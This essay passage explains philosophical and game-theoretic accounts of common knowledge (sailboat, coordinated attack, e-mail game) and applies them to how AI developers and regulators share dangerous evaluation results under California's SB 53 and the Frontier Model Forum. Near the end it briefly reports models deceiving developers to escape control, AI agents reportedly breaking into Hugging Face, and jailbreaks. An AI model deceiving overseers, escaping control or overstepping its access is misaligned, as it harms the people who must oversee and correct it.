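Schiffer's and Lewis's conditions show how a chain could arise from a situation, but not that people have the chain in mind when something is out in the open. Peacocke objected that tacit beliefs can't explain what the parents experience as they watch their son's first steps. He puts the endless part of the chain in their surroundings instead. If the mother sees that the father is looking at the boy, the father can see that she sees this, and so on. Every level is there to be perceived, although nobody could take in all of them. Peacocke calls this "mutual open-ended perceptual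 availability".

Availability by itself isn't enough. Someone who is only just discovering that other people notice what he is looking at may be in a situation like this without realising it. Peacocke therefore sets three conditions for full joint attention:

- The parents are attending to the same object.
- Each is aware that their attention is available to the other in this open-ended way.
- Each is aware that this whole state of awareness exists, including the awareness that this condition describes.

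The last condition refers to itself, and Peacocke uses two imaginary encyclopedias to show why this matters. One contains the sentence "Rome is Italy's capital and this encyclopedia contains this conjunction". Anyone who accepts the sentence has to accept that the encyclopedia contains it, that the encyclopedia is committed to containing it, and so on without end. The other encyclopedia states that Rome is Italy's capital and that it contains the information that Rome is Italy's capital. Nothing further follows, because this sentence doesn't mention itself as a whole.

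This is the same device as Barwise's fixed point, but with awareness in place of knowledge. Peacocke says that the parents could in principle reach any particular level by working out what their shared awareness contains.

Peacocke's objection succeeds against the claim that the parents experience a tacit chain of beliefs, but it is weaker against the claim that Schiffer's conditions put them in a position to know each level. Peacocke thinks joint attention often makes common knowledge possible, so watching something together can be a basis in Lewis's sense. But people who read the same document at separate desks aren't jointly perceiving anything, so they need a different kind of basis.

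Wilby argues that tacit beliefs can't explain action either. Suppose two generals will win only if they attack together. A conclusion that a general hasn't drawn from what he knows can't affect what he does. If someone talks him through the higher levels until he is convinced, he then needs to know that the other general is convinced too, and that the other general knows the same about him, so the chain starts again. Wilby concludes that Schiffer's defence fails as long as common knowledge is taken to be the chain itself.

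He proposes that it is the finite base instead. His argument starts from an odd link between F and G. Being F is enough for Sally to know that Andrew is G, and people can only know things that are true, so if Sally is F, Andrew must be G. By the same reasoning, if Andrew is G, Sally must be F. Wilby compares them to a couple so much in love that each is happy if and only if the other is. If they are unhappy, they will stay that way unless both become happy at the same moment. It would be a strange coincidence if separate properties of two people always appeared together like this.

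If F and G are really a single property that belongs to the pair, there is no coincidence to explain. Nobody wonders how Sally came to be sitting opposite Andrew at exactly the moment when Andrew was sitting opposite Sally. Wilby calls the shared property H and rewrites Schiffer's conditions as follows:

1. Sally and Andrew are H.
2. Being H is enough for both of them to know that there is a candle and that they are H.
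3. If being H is enough for both of them to know some fact, it is also enough for both of them to know that it is enough.

These conditions generate the same levels as before, but Wilby no longer needs the levels to explain why the two can act together. Generals who both see a signal flare can attack without first working through any levels. If one starts to wonder whether the other saw it, he could reassure himself by working through a few, just as someone who can count could work out which number follows 10,545.

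The drawback is that Sally and Andrew must literally share a state of mind, which can't be broken down into what each of them knows. Wilby admits that this sounds suspect, but defends it by pointing to research on infants, who seem to attend to things together with adults years before they can reason about what other people believe. Nagel (2024) has since proposed a similar view in *Common knowledge and its limits*, where a group has common knowledge when its members share a single state of knowing, which they can reach by exchanging signals such as eye contact.

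Wilby's proposal explains why people in a shared situation can act without hesitation. It is less helpful when we don't know whether they are in one. To find out whether two organisations have property H, we would still need to ask what each can tell about the other, which leads back to conditions like Lewis's.

### The sailboat

All these accounts imply, or seem to imply, that perfect reasoners would have common knowledge of whatever is out in the open between them. Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that this claim is false.

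Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a stage between them. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a randomly chosen boat. If the new mast is taller and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses when the new mast isn't taller, or when the other doesn't press, pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall. It is obviously taller than 100 cm, and this fact is as open between the players as any fact could be.

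But people's eyes aren't perfectly accurate. Lederman supposes, roughly in line with experiments on judging sizes, that when two masts differ in height by 3%, people can tell which is taller 80% of the time. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. Roman also knows that if it does look 291 cm tall to her, for all she knows it looks about 282 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to Roman.

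The argument alternates between the two players, and the height falls by 3% at each step. After 37 steps it is about 97 cm, which is shorter than the toy. One more step goes from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is, so at level 38 the players don't have mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They therefore don't have common knowledge of it. Neither player has made a mistake, and the argument holds even if each knows their own mind perfectly. They lack common knowledge only because neither can tell exactly how things look to the other.

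Lederman extends the argument to other kinds of facts. Small differences in a voice's loudness and pitch could lead, step by step, to the possibility that the speaker was only making animal noises. Small differences in colour and shape could lead to the possibility that Roman is a rock and so knows nothing. If so, the two players have no common knowledge. The difficulty with the mast would also arise when an official reads out a test result.

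Lederman acknowledges that he hasn't proved that people never have common knowledge. His argument requires the players to have a lot of open information about eyesight, including a specific figure for how much it varies. In the story, the hosts teach them this before the game, but ordinary people rarely know this about one another. He also notes that the argument doesn't affect some accounts of openness. The sailboat example poses no problem if a fact's being open requires only mutual knowledge at some level below 37.

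Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the players lack common knowledge but argue that Lewis's account can still explain why the height of the mast is open between them. They take the basis to be the scene, in which the players can clearly see the stage and each other. The scene gives Roman reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe this, and so on at every level.

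The zigzag doesn't undermine these reasons, because someone can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. Suppose the margin of error is 9 cm. If the mast were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe that it was between 282 and 300 cm. Roman can't rule out that it is 291 cm tall, but he has no reason to believe that it is. So he has no reason to believe that Columba is in that position. The zigzag produces an endless series of possibilities that the players can't rule out, but it doesn't give them reason to believe any of them.

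This reply protects Lewis's account because Lewis never claimed that people have knowledge at every level. But Lederman maintains that his own premises are at least as plausible if we replace knowledge with justified belief, so Bozdag and Roy's reply works only if people can have reason to believe something without being fully justified in believing it. They also assume that the scene is a suitable basis and that the players share standards of inference.

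One could also question whether every step of the zigzag is possible. Suppose the hosts owned only two boats, with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm, and nobody misjudged a height by more than 10%. The tall mast would look at least 270 cm to anyone, so both players would always know which boat it was. If they had common knowledge of these facts about the boats and eyesight, the appearance of the tall boat would be a public event in Aumann's sense, and the zigzag would stop well above 100 cm. Lederman could reply that they can't have common knowledge of those facts either, so the example doesn't refute him. But it does show that imperfect senses alone don't rule out common knowledge.

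In practice, the sailboat example counts more against defining openness as common knowledge than against relying on shared situations. The chain breaks at level 38, and few people can follow even five. The example leaves intact Lewis's weaker claim that a good basis gives everyone reason to believe the fact at every level they might want to consider.

### Four conditions for a basis

Lewis's conditions can be restated as four questions to ask about any meeting, report or announcement that might serve as a basis:

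1. **Does the situation obtain?** If B wrongly believes that R attended the meeting, B may be confident about what R knows when R has heard nothing.
2. **Does everyone in the group know that it obtains?** This is L1. A report that the regulator publishes but B never opens fails here.
3. **Does it show each of them that the others know?** This is L2. B's tip-off from a former employee of A fails here, because it doesn't tell B whether R knows.
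4. **Does everyone draw the same conclusion from it, and know that the others do?** This combines L3 with shared standards of inference. If the official reads out "the model has passed threshold T" and R can't tell whether B takes this as a warning or as a faulty test, they have common knowledge of what the official said but not of the danger.

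## How much shared knowledge coordination needs

An official who reads a result aloud to A, B and R in one room can satisfy all four conditions at once. More often, developers and regulators would have to send one another documents, which can arrive late or not at all. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s and 1980s because machines on a network can coordinate only by sending messages. They proved that some kinds of joint action require full common knowledge and that unreliable messages can't supply it. Economists and philosophers have since debated how much ordinary coordination also requires full common knowledge.

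### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army occupy hilltops on either side of a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if both attack at the same time, and a division that attacks alone loses badly. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Tonight he happens to get through every time. How many trips must he make before the generals can attack?

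No number of confirmations is enough for two armies to coordinate an attack if any message might be lost. Suppose North sends "attack at dawn" and South receives it. North doesn't know that it arrived and won't attack in doubt. South realises this and sends a confirmation. But South doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, North won't attack. So North has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

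The computer scientist Jim Gray named the problem in 1978, though others had published a similar argument three years earlier. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack even if that message never comes. The plan would therefore work with one delivery fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, so South would have to join an attack that nobody has told him about.

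Halpern and Moses explained the failure in terms of knowledge. Under a plan that guarantees a joint attack, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too. The attack is therefore a public event in Aumann's sense, which makes it common knowledge whenever it happens. They then proved that where any message can fail, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so with no messages arriving. For example, two generals with perfectly matched clocks have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without a messenger. But the generals won't attack if no messages arrive, so an attack can't become common knowledge, and they never attack.

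Each delivery adds a level of mutual knowledge, so the generals can reach level 10 or level 1,000 if the messenger survives. But no finite level is enough for them, unlike at the barbecue, where the level needed was always finite and depended on the number of messy faces.

According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals fail because their task requires common knowledge, which they can't get. So they could look for a better way to communicate or settle for a less demanding task.

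Halpern and Moses showed that even if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. But most people who coordinate do so without a guarantee, and the generals can still make it very likely that both attack. For example, North could send three messengers by separate routes and attack at dawn regardless, while South attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger has a 10% chance of failing, North ends up attacking alone one time in a thousand.

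### When messages arrive late

Common knowledge can be impossible to reach even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two processors, R2 and D2, and their example can be adapted to a developer and a regulator. Suppose developer A files evaluation result E with regulator R. A filing reaches the right official either the same day or exactly one day later, and A and R have common knowledge of this. A sends the filing on Monday without a date on it.

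- By Tuesday, A can be sure that R has the filing. So A knows that R knows E.
- If R received it on Tuesday, then as far as R can tell, A sent it that same day. In that case A wouldn't be sure of its arrival until Wednesday. So R can't be sure before Wednesday that A knows that R knows.
- A doesn't know which day the filing arrived. So A has to wait until Wednesday to know that R knows that A knows that R knows.

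Each further round takes another day. A and R can continue up the chain for as long as they have patience, but they will never complete it.

The delay alone doesn't cause this. If A and R both knew that filings always take exactly one day, it would be common knowledge on Tuesday that A had sent one. Writing the date on the filing would also work if they share a calendar. Both could then tell that the filing must have arrived by Tuesday, and that the other could tell this too.

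Strictly speaking, though, no two clocks agree perfectly and nobody knows exactly when a message will arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact becomes common knowledge under these conditions. They apply this to people too. When the father tells the children that one of them is muddy, each child takes in his words at a slightly different moment, so they don't quite get common knowledge. The argument resembles Lederman's about the sailboat, but uses small differences in timing instead of in how tall the mast looks.

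Halpern and Moses therefore define three weaker states. Each is a variant of Barwise's fixed point, C = K¹(E and C), with a looser condition in place of "everyone knows":

- *Within an interval.* Everyone comes to know E, and that this state holds, within the same stretch of time, such as a day. This suits actions that people must take within a day of each other.
- *Eventual.* Everyone comes to know these things at some time, with no limit on how long it takes. This suits actions that everyone must take sooner or later.
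- *Timestamped.* Everyone knows these things when their own clock shows a particular time, such as noon on Friday. This suits work that proceeds in stages.

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on how closely people's clocks agree. If the clocks agree exactly, it amounts to common knowledge at noon on Friday. If they differ by up to an hour, it gives common knowledge within an interval of an hour. If we know only that each clock will show noon on Friday at some point, it gives only eventual common knowledge.

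Which of these states messages can produce depends on how reliable they are:

| Messages | Common knowledge | Within an interval | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|
| May never arrive | No | No | No |
| Always arrive, with no limit on the delay | No | No | Yes |
| Always arrive within a known window, undated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always arrive within a known window, dated by a shared clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

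Much of what a regulator might want from developers needs only the weaker states of shared knowledge. If A and B must both strengthen their security within thirty days of a result, one can read the report a day after the other without harm. But acting too soon can do harm. Halpern and Moses describe a "window of vulnerability" in databases, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others haven't. Likewise, if A halts a release on Monday because it believes B has already read the report, B may go ahead with its own release that evening and read the report on Tuesday.

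Halpern and Moses also explain why people can usually ignore the problem. They argue that people can safely act as if a fact were common knowledge if nobody will ever come across anything that contradicts this. The children will never find out that one of them understood the father a fraction of a second late, and nothing they do depends on it.

### A joint pause as an e-mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but a developer deciding whether to pause would presumably weigh the odds. Rubinstein (1989, *The Electronic Mail Game*) gave the players probabilities and payoffs and found that the problem remained. The version below uses the payoffs from Morris (2002, *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*), as presented by Lederman (2017, *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*). Lederman notes that the result is harder to avoid in this version than in Rubinstein's original.

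Suppose that before A tests its newest model, A and B both think there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous enough to justify a joint pause. Only A sees the result. If the danger is real, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| A continues | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the danger isn't real, continuing still pays 0, and a developer that pauses loses 2 whatever the other does. So each developer wants to pause only if the danger is real and the other pauses too. (A later section considers games in which continuing pays more whatever the other does.)

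How confident must a developer be that the other will pause? Let q be the probability it gives to this, when it already knows that the danger is real. Pausing gains 1 with probability q and loses 2 with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is

q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2.

This is above zero only if q is more than 2/3.

If A finds danger, its computer automatically sends B's computer a report. Whenever either computer receives a message, it sends one back. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average, nine messages get through, and each adds a level of mutual knowledge that the danger is real.

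Now suppose that A and B are both rational, in the sense that they maximise their expected payoffs, and that both are certain of this, certain that the other is certain, and so on. We can work out what they will do, starting from the case with the fewest messages:

1. **A finds no danger.** Pausing would lose 2, so A continues.
2. **B receives nothing.** Either there is no danger, which had a probability of 0.5, or there is danger and A's report got lost, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So B thinks it 0.5/0.55 = 91% likely that there is no danger. Even if B were sure that A would pause in the other case, pausing would lose it about 1.7 on average. B continues.
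3. **A sends its report and gets no reply.** Either the report got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and B's reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So A thinks it 0.1/0.19 = 53% likely that B never got the report. In that case B continues, as step 2 showed. The chance that B pauses is therefore at most 47%, and A needs 67%. A continues.
4. **B gets the report, replies and hears no more.** By the same arithmetic, B thinks it 53% likely that its reply got lost. If so, A is in the position described in step 3 and continues. B continues.
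5. **A gets B's reply, confirms it and hears no more.** A thinks it 53% likely that its confirmation got lost, which would leave B as in step 4. A continues.

The same argument applies however many messages get through. After a hundred messages, A and B have level 100 of mutual knowledge that the danger is real, but they both continue, even though they would both be better off if they both paused.

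A more reliable connection wouldn't help. If only 1% of messages got lost, a developer waiting for a reply would still put the probability that its last message got lost at 0.01/0.0199 = 50.3%. When no reply comes, either the developer's message or the reply got lost, and the developer's message is always slightly more likely to be the lost one. So the chance that the other side pauses never gets above one half in these calculations.

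With a 10% loss rate, A could pause at step 3 if the penalty for pausing alone were less than 0.9 instead of 2, provided that A expected B to pause on receiving the report. A 47% chance of gaining 1 would then outweigh a 53% chance of the penalty. Protecting a developer from the penalty for pausing alone could therefore make it worthwhile to pause, which no number of confirmations can do.

### Exchanges that stop

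The most direct reply to this result is that real exchanges don't work like Rubinstein's e-mail game. Rubinstein pointed out that the players can coordinate if everyone knows in advance that messages will stop after a set number. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied this case in detail in 2001, in work that Lederman describes. Lederman adds that everyday communication always stops in this way, so the e-mail game differs from it in an important respect.

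In the simplest case, the computers can send only one message, which is A's report to B that it has found danger. Suppose A plans to pause if it finds danger and B plans to pause if it gets the report. A is 90% sure the report arrived, so it expects an average payoff of 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 from pausing. If B gets the report, it knows A has found danger and will pause, so B gains 1 by pausing too. Neither has a reason to change its plan.

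Oddly, A and B can pause together here with less knowledge than in the long exchange, where they couldn't do so even after a hundred automatic confirmations. If the report arrives, they have mutual knowledge at level 1 but not at level 2, since A can't be certain that B received it. A can still rely on the 90% because it doesn't expect a reply and so learns nothing from not getting one, whereas it should worry about a missing reply when B's computer sends them automatically.

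A limit of two messages also works. B pauses if it gets the report, and A pauses only if it gets B's reply. B is 90% sure that its reply arrived, which is above two thirds.

A limit makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A and B each expect the other to continue regardless, they will both continue, and neither will have made a mistake. They also need some reason to expect each other to pause, such as an agreement made before the test.

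*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players, instead of leaving one to inform the other. This also makes coordination possible if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. Suppose R sends the result to A and B separately, each message independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, and nobody replies. A developer that receives the result is 90% sure that the other has it too, so with the payoffs used here, both can pause. They could do so with any loss rate below one third.

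Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds under some other changes to the game. It holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet openly but never all at once. If A meets B, B meets R and R meets A, the three may still be unable to act together, even though nothing was secret at any of the meetings.

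### How sure is sure enough?

What the successful cases have in common is that each developer is sure enough of the other. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a way to state this precisely. Say that someone p-believes a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. A fact E is common p-belief in a group if some event M occurs and two conditions hold whenever M occurs:

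1. Everyone gives M a probability of at least p.
2. Everyone gives E a probability of at least p.

M plays the same role as a basis, or a public event in Aumann's account, except that people need only be fairly sure of it. One could also try to define an approximation through an endless chain, in which everyone p-believes E, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on. Lederman notes that the two definitions agree when p is 1 but differ when p is lower. The version with M is standard.

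In the exchange with a single report, let M be the event that the report reaches B. When M occurs, B is certain of it and A is 90% sure of it, and both are certain of the danger. The danger is therefore common 0.9-belief, which exceeds the two thirds the developers need, so they can pause.

With automatic replies, the same choice of M gives a much lower figure. If A's report arrives but the reply gets lost, A assigns only a 47% probability to its report having arrived. The danger is therefore common 0.47-belief, which isn't enough for coordination.

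Choosing a different M does not make the danger common 2/3-belief, however many messages arrive. If A has had no reply, it is 53% sure that its report got lost and 47% sure that it arrived. Neither figure reaches two thirds alone, so M has to include both cases. If the report got lost, B has received nothing, and B must also give M a probability of at least two thirds. Since B thinks it 91% likely that there is no danger, M must also include the case with no danger. In that case A is certain that the model is safe, which breaks condition 2. If we start from a case with more messages, the same reasoning requires M to include the case with one message fewer, and so on back to the case with no danger.

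This explains why a few levels of near-certainty can be more useful than a hundred levels of knowledge. It also gives an organiser a target level of confidence. If a developer loses c by pausing alone and gains 1 from a joint pause, each developer must be at least c/(1 + c) confident that the other will pause. That threshold is 67% for a loss of 2 and 90% for a loss of 9, and the single report would only just be enough to meet the second.

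People may also not be fully certain of the rules of the game or of each other's rationality. According to Lederman, Monderer and Samet's results show that, for suitable values of p, players can have common p-belief in both and still coordinate after finitely many messages, even in the e-mail game. He suggests one might conclude from this that theories of behaviour need common p-belief instead of common knowledge, but he doesn't think people have common p-belief either. He thinks his argument in *Uncommon Knowledge*, where the sailboat appears, rules out every approximation to common knowledge.

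### Should we believe the result?

Lederman thinks the e-mail game is evidence against its own assumptions. In his example, the generals exchange seventeen messages during the night, with North repeatedly risking his messenger's life, and then both stay in camp. They would have trouble explaining this to their queen. If a theory implies that rational generals would behave this way, Lederman argues, we should look for a false premise.

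A general could attack without common knowledge even if he keeps careful track of who knows what. Lederman accepts that some people may attack because they lose track, but a careful general might think, "South has received three messages. He doesn't know that I got his last one, but any sensible person would attack by now, so he will, and so should I." This general knows that common knowledge has failed, and his reasoning still seems fine. His case is one objection to the view that the generals get common knowledge somewhere around the fifth or sixth message. Another is that anyone who says seventeen messages are enough for common knowledge must also say that seventeen of the professor's whispers would be, which would undercut the main argument for thinking that openness requires common knowledge.

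Lederman rejects the premise that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. In the pause game, step 2 requires B to be certain that A is rational. Step 3 requires A to be certain that B is rational and that B is certain A is rational. Each later step requires another level of certainty, so the full argument requires all of them. Lederman shows that if certainty about rationality stops at any finite level, rational players can coordinate.

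His example starts with a small amount of suspicion. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is too eager and will pause as soon as it has sent its first report, without waiting for a reply. This would be irrational of A, as step 3 showed. Suppose B also thinks there is a 40% chance that A is sensible and will pause only after getting a reply. When B has received the report and answered it, the probability it gives to A's pausing is

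0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.79.

This is above two thirds, so B should pause. If a sensible A has received one reply, is 60% sure that B reasons in this way, and otherwise expects B to pause after two messages, the same calculation makes A 79% confident that B will pause. So A should pause as well. For this to happen, it is enough that B might think A is irrational, or that A might think B thinks so, even though both are rational.

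Lederman agrees that players with common knowledge of rationality would be unable to coordinate an attack, but he doesn't think this brings the paradox back. Our intuition that it can be sensible to attack doesn't commit us to thinking it would be sensible for people with unlimited certainty about each other. He compares the assumption of common knowledge to the point masses of classical physics. Treating a planet as a point makes the mathematics easier and often gives the right answer. In his view, saying that everyday coordination requires common knowledge is like concluding from this that planets have no size.

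Lederman is right that people can decide rationally without being certain that others will, so a company can choose well while unsure whether its rival will. His argument also makes it hard to maintain that A and B need common knowledge of a result before either can sensibly pause.

However, his solution depends on what the players suspect each other of. In his example, B suspects that A may pause too readily, which makes B more willing to pause. B could equally suspect that A will never pause. If B gives this more than a one-third chance, it can't be two-thirds sure that A will pause, and no amount of shared evidence about the danger will change its decision. Giving up common knowledge of rationality makes joint action possible again, but it doesn't explain why people expect each other to take part. Lederman's explanation is that people rely on their experience of how others have acted in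 similar situations. Developers that had never paused together would have little such experience.

### What people do in experiments

In experiments with close relatives of the e-mail game, people don't behave as the induction predicts. Lederman cites several studies in which players often chose the equivalent of pausing after only a few messages. He adds that these results describe how people play when they first encounter the games.

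Lederman argues that much ordinary coordination has the same structure as the generals' problem, which is a reason not to dismiss such behaviour as a mistake in an unfamiliar task. People often make plans through messages that may not arrive, and act after one or two. He concedes that in perhaps the most common cases the sender can tell that the message has arrived, which the generals can't.

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that compared public with private information directly. Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together. In some conditions, a messenger told the two about the payoffs separately, and participants might also hear that their partner knew, or that their partner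 knew that they knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both. More people chose to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than after the private messages. The researchers concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, and not just as more levels of knowing what the other person knows.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, found a weaker effect. Their participants chose between a safe payoff and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the same exact figure for what the risky option was worth, and in others each person saw a slightly different private estimate. In theory this matters because small private errors can leave only one reasonable way to play, while a shared exact figure leaves several. People behaved much the same in both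 kinds of session, though those who saw the shared figure were somewhat more willing to take the risk that would benefit everyone.

The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why the effects differ in size. People with slightly different estimates can still assume that everyone else has a similar one. Someone who hears from a messenger in private may not know whether anyone else has heard. A developer that learns of a rival's result from a former employee is more like the person who hears from the messenger.

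Both studies count against the strict theory that coordination requires common knowledge. If it did, nobody who understood the situation should have taken the risk because of private messages, and a small private error should have mattered more than it did. But people in both studies were more willing to take the risk when the information was public, which suggests that publicity does make a difference.

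Economists often explain results like these with "level-k" models, in which each person reasons through only a limited number of steps. Someone who stops after two steps never reaches the later stages of the induction, so they may be willing to pause after a few messages. Lederman says such models do better in the laboratory than models that assume common knowledge of rationality, and he knows of no study that supports that assumption. Level-k models also fit the evidence that most people lose track of nested beliefs within a few levels.

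Lederman doesn't accept that the experiments show coordination needs common knowledge in the formal sense. The loudspeaker makes the payoffs public, and people may respond to that without having infinitely many levels of knowledge. The studies don't distinguish between the two explanations. The distinction matters less to an organiser than to a philosopher, because the loudspeaker works better than the messenger on either explanation. It is less clear how far the results apply to companies. The participants decided for themselves, usually within minutes and for small sums, whereas a developer's decision to pause would involve many people who could each ask what the other side was likely to do.

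## Ways of sharing evaluation results and who then knows what

In the messenger and loudspeaker experiments, the researchers decided how the news reached each participant. AI evaluation results travel by routes that companies and governments set up for other reasons, such as oversight or security. For each route, we can ask who gets the result and whether the first three conditions for a basis hold: the situation obtains, everyone in the group knows that it does, and each of them can tell from the situation that the others know. As before, E is the result that A's newest model has passed threshold T, and the group is A, its rival B and the regulator R.

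### Filing in confidence

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They concern catastrophic risk, which in this law means a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, divides what these companies must disclose as follows:

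| Document | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: how the company sets danger thresholds and responds when a model passes one | At all times, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Transparency report: summaries of the company's risk assessments for a model, with their results | Before or at the model's release | Anyone |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Officials who need to know |
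| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Officials, who may pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government |

E is a test result, not an incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. If A hasn't released the model, it doesn't have to publish a report yet, because that duty begins only when outsiders can use the model, and giving it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The only remaining requirement that could cover E is the three-monthly summary. If A already uses the model internally and its risk assessment covers E, R will learn of E from that summary, in confidence, perhaps three months after A does.

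California's Office of Emergency Services, R in this example, accepts the confidential documents through a secure online portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. Suppose A files on 1 March and gets a dated receipt, R knows that A has the receipt, and A can count on R's officials to read what arrives that day. The filing then meets all three conditions for A and R, so they can have common knowledge of E.

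Suppose A files a summary whether or not the model passed T. A and R have read the summary and can tell the two cases apart, so "the model passed T" is a public event between them in Aumann's sense. B sees nothing in either case, and it can't request the summary because these filings are exempt from the state's public records law. B therefore doesn't know whether the model passed T, so the group of three lacks even level 1 knowledge that it did.

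But A, B and R all know the law. If all three can count on A to obey it, they can have common knowledge that A has filed something. B knows that R knows what A's summary contains, but B doesn't know the contents itself.

R has few ways to inform B. The officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but not to rival developers. From January 2027 the Office must also give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. If the public can read it, B could sometimes work out which company had an incident. The cook's announcement at the barbecue was anonymous too, since he said only that at least one person was messy. Suppose the law covers only A and B, and the yearly report mentions a single incident. If B had no incident, it can conclude that A had one. With ten companies, B could conclude only that one of the other nine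 did. In both cases, B would learn about incidents but not about test results like E.

The law also defines incidents narrowly. Of the four kinds that developers must report, three require that someone has already been harmed or that a catastrophic risk has caused damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies in September to recommend ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also argues that California must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Wider reporting would help R, but B would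 know no more than before unless R then said something in public.

A regulator can make its view of a developer public by suing. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that 80 incidents, including a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, showed a "loss of control" at the company. OpenAI's rivals now know that California takes this view, and OpenAI knows that they can know it. A lawsuit is about as close as a regulator can get to telling everyone at once, but this one came months after the break-in.

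Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties to evaluate models and report on them. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish them. If only the AI Office had A's definition of T, B could hear that A's model had passed T and still not know what that meant. A company that falls under both laws has to publish its framework anyway, so in this respect California's rule benefits rivals and regulators elsewhere.

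### Telling rivals in confidence

Developers can also tell one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share some safety information voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the pilot: those four, with Google represented by Google DeepMind, plus Amazon and Meta. They can share three kinds of information:

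- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

E would belong to the last kind. It is hard to tell how often members share results like it. The Frontier Model Forum says in its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have shared the information that the agreement covers. But the examples it gives are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. B would not learn from any of these that A's newest model had become dangerous.

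Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works, and the details matter for common knowledge. If A posts E where every member can see it and can see who else has access, the post can satisfy the first three conditions among the members, provided they check for new posts and know that the others do. If A instead sends E to each member separately, each may wonder whether the others got it, like the students who each heard the professor's whisper.

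Sharing is also voluntary, which limits what members can learn from silence. At the barbecue, Cathy could learn something from Mark staying still only because she knew when he would have moved. If members had to report every threshold their models passed, and everyone knew that they complied, B could infer from A's silence that A's model was still below T. Under a voluntary agreement, A may be silent because its model is below T or because A prefers not to report that it passed.

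R isn't part of the exchange. In May 2026 the Forum said it was still exploring how to share information with governments. It also warned against rules under which sharing information with other members would trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. The worry is sensible, and B may well hear more because R is excluded. But this means A and B can have common knowledge of E while R knows nothing about it, which is the reverse of the California filing.

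Using both channels wouldn't solve the problem. If A filed E with R and shared it with B through the Forum, but neither R nor B knew about the other disclosure, level 2 would fail, as it did when B heard about E from a former employee of A. A could do better by sending R and B a single letter naming both as recipients.

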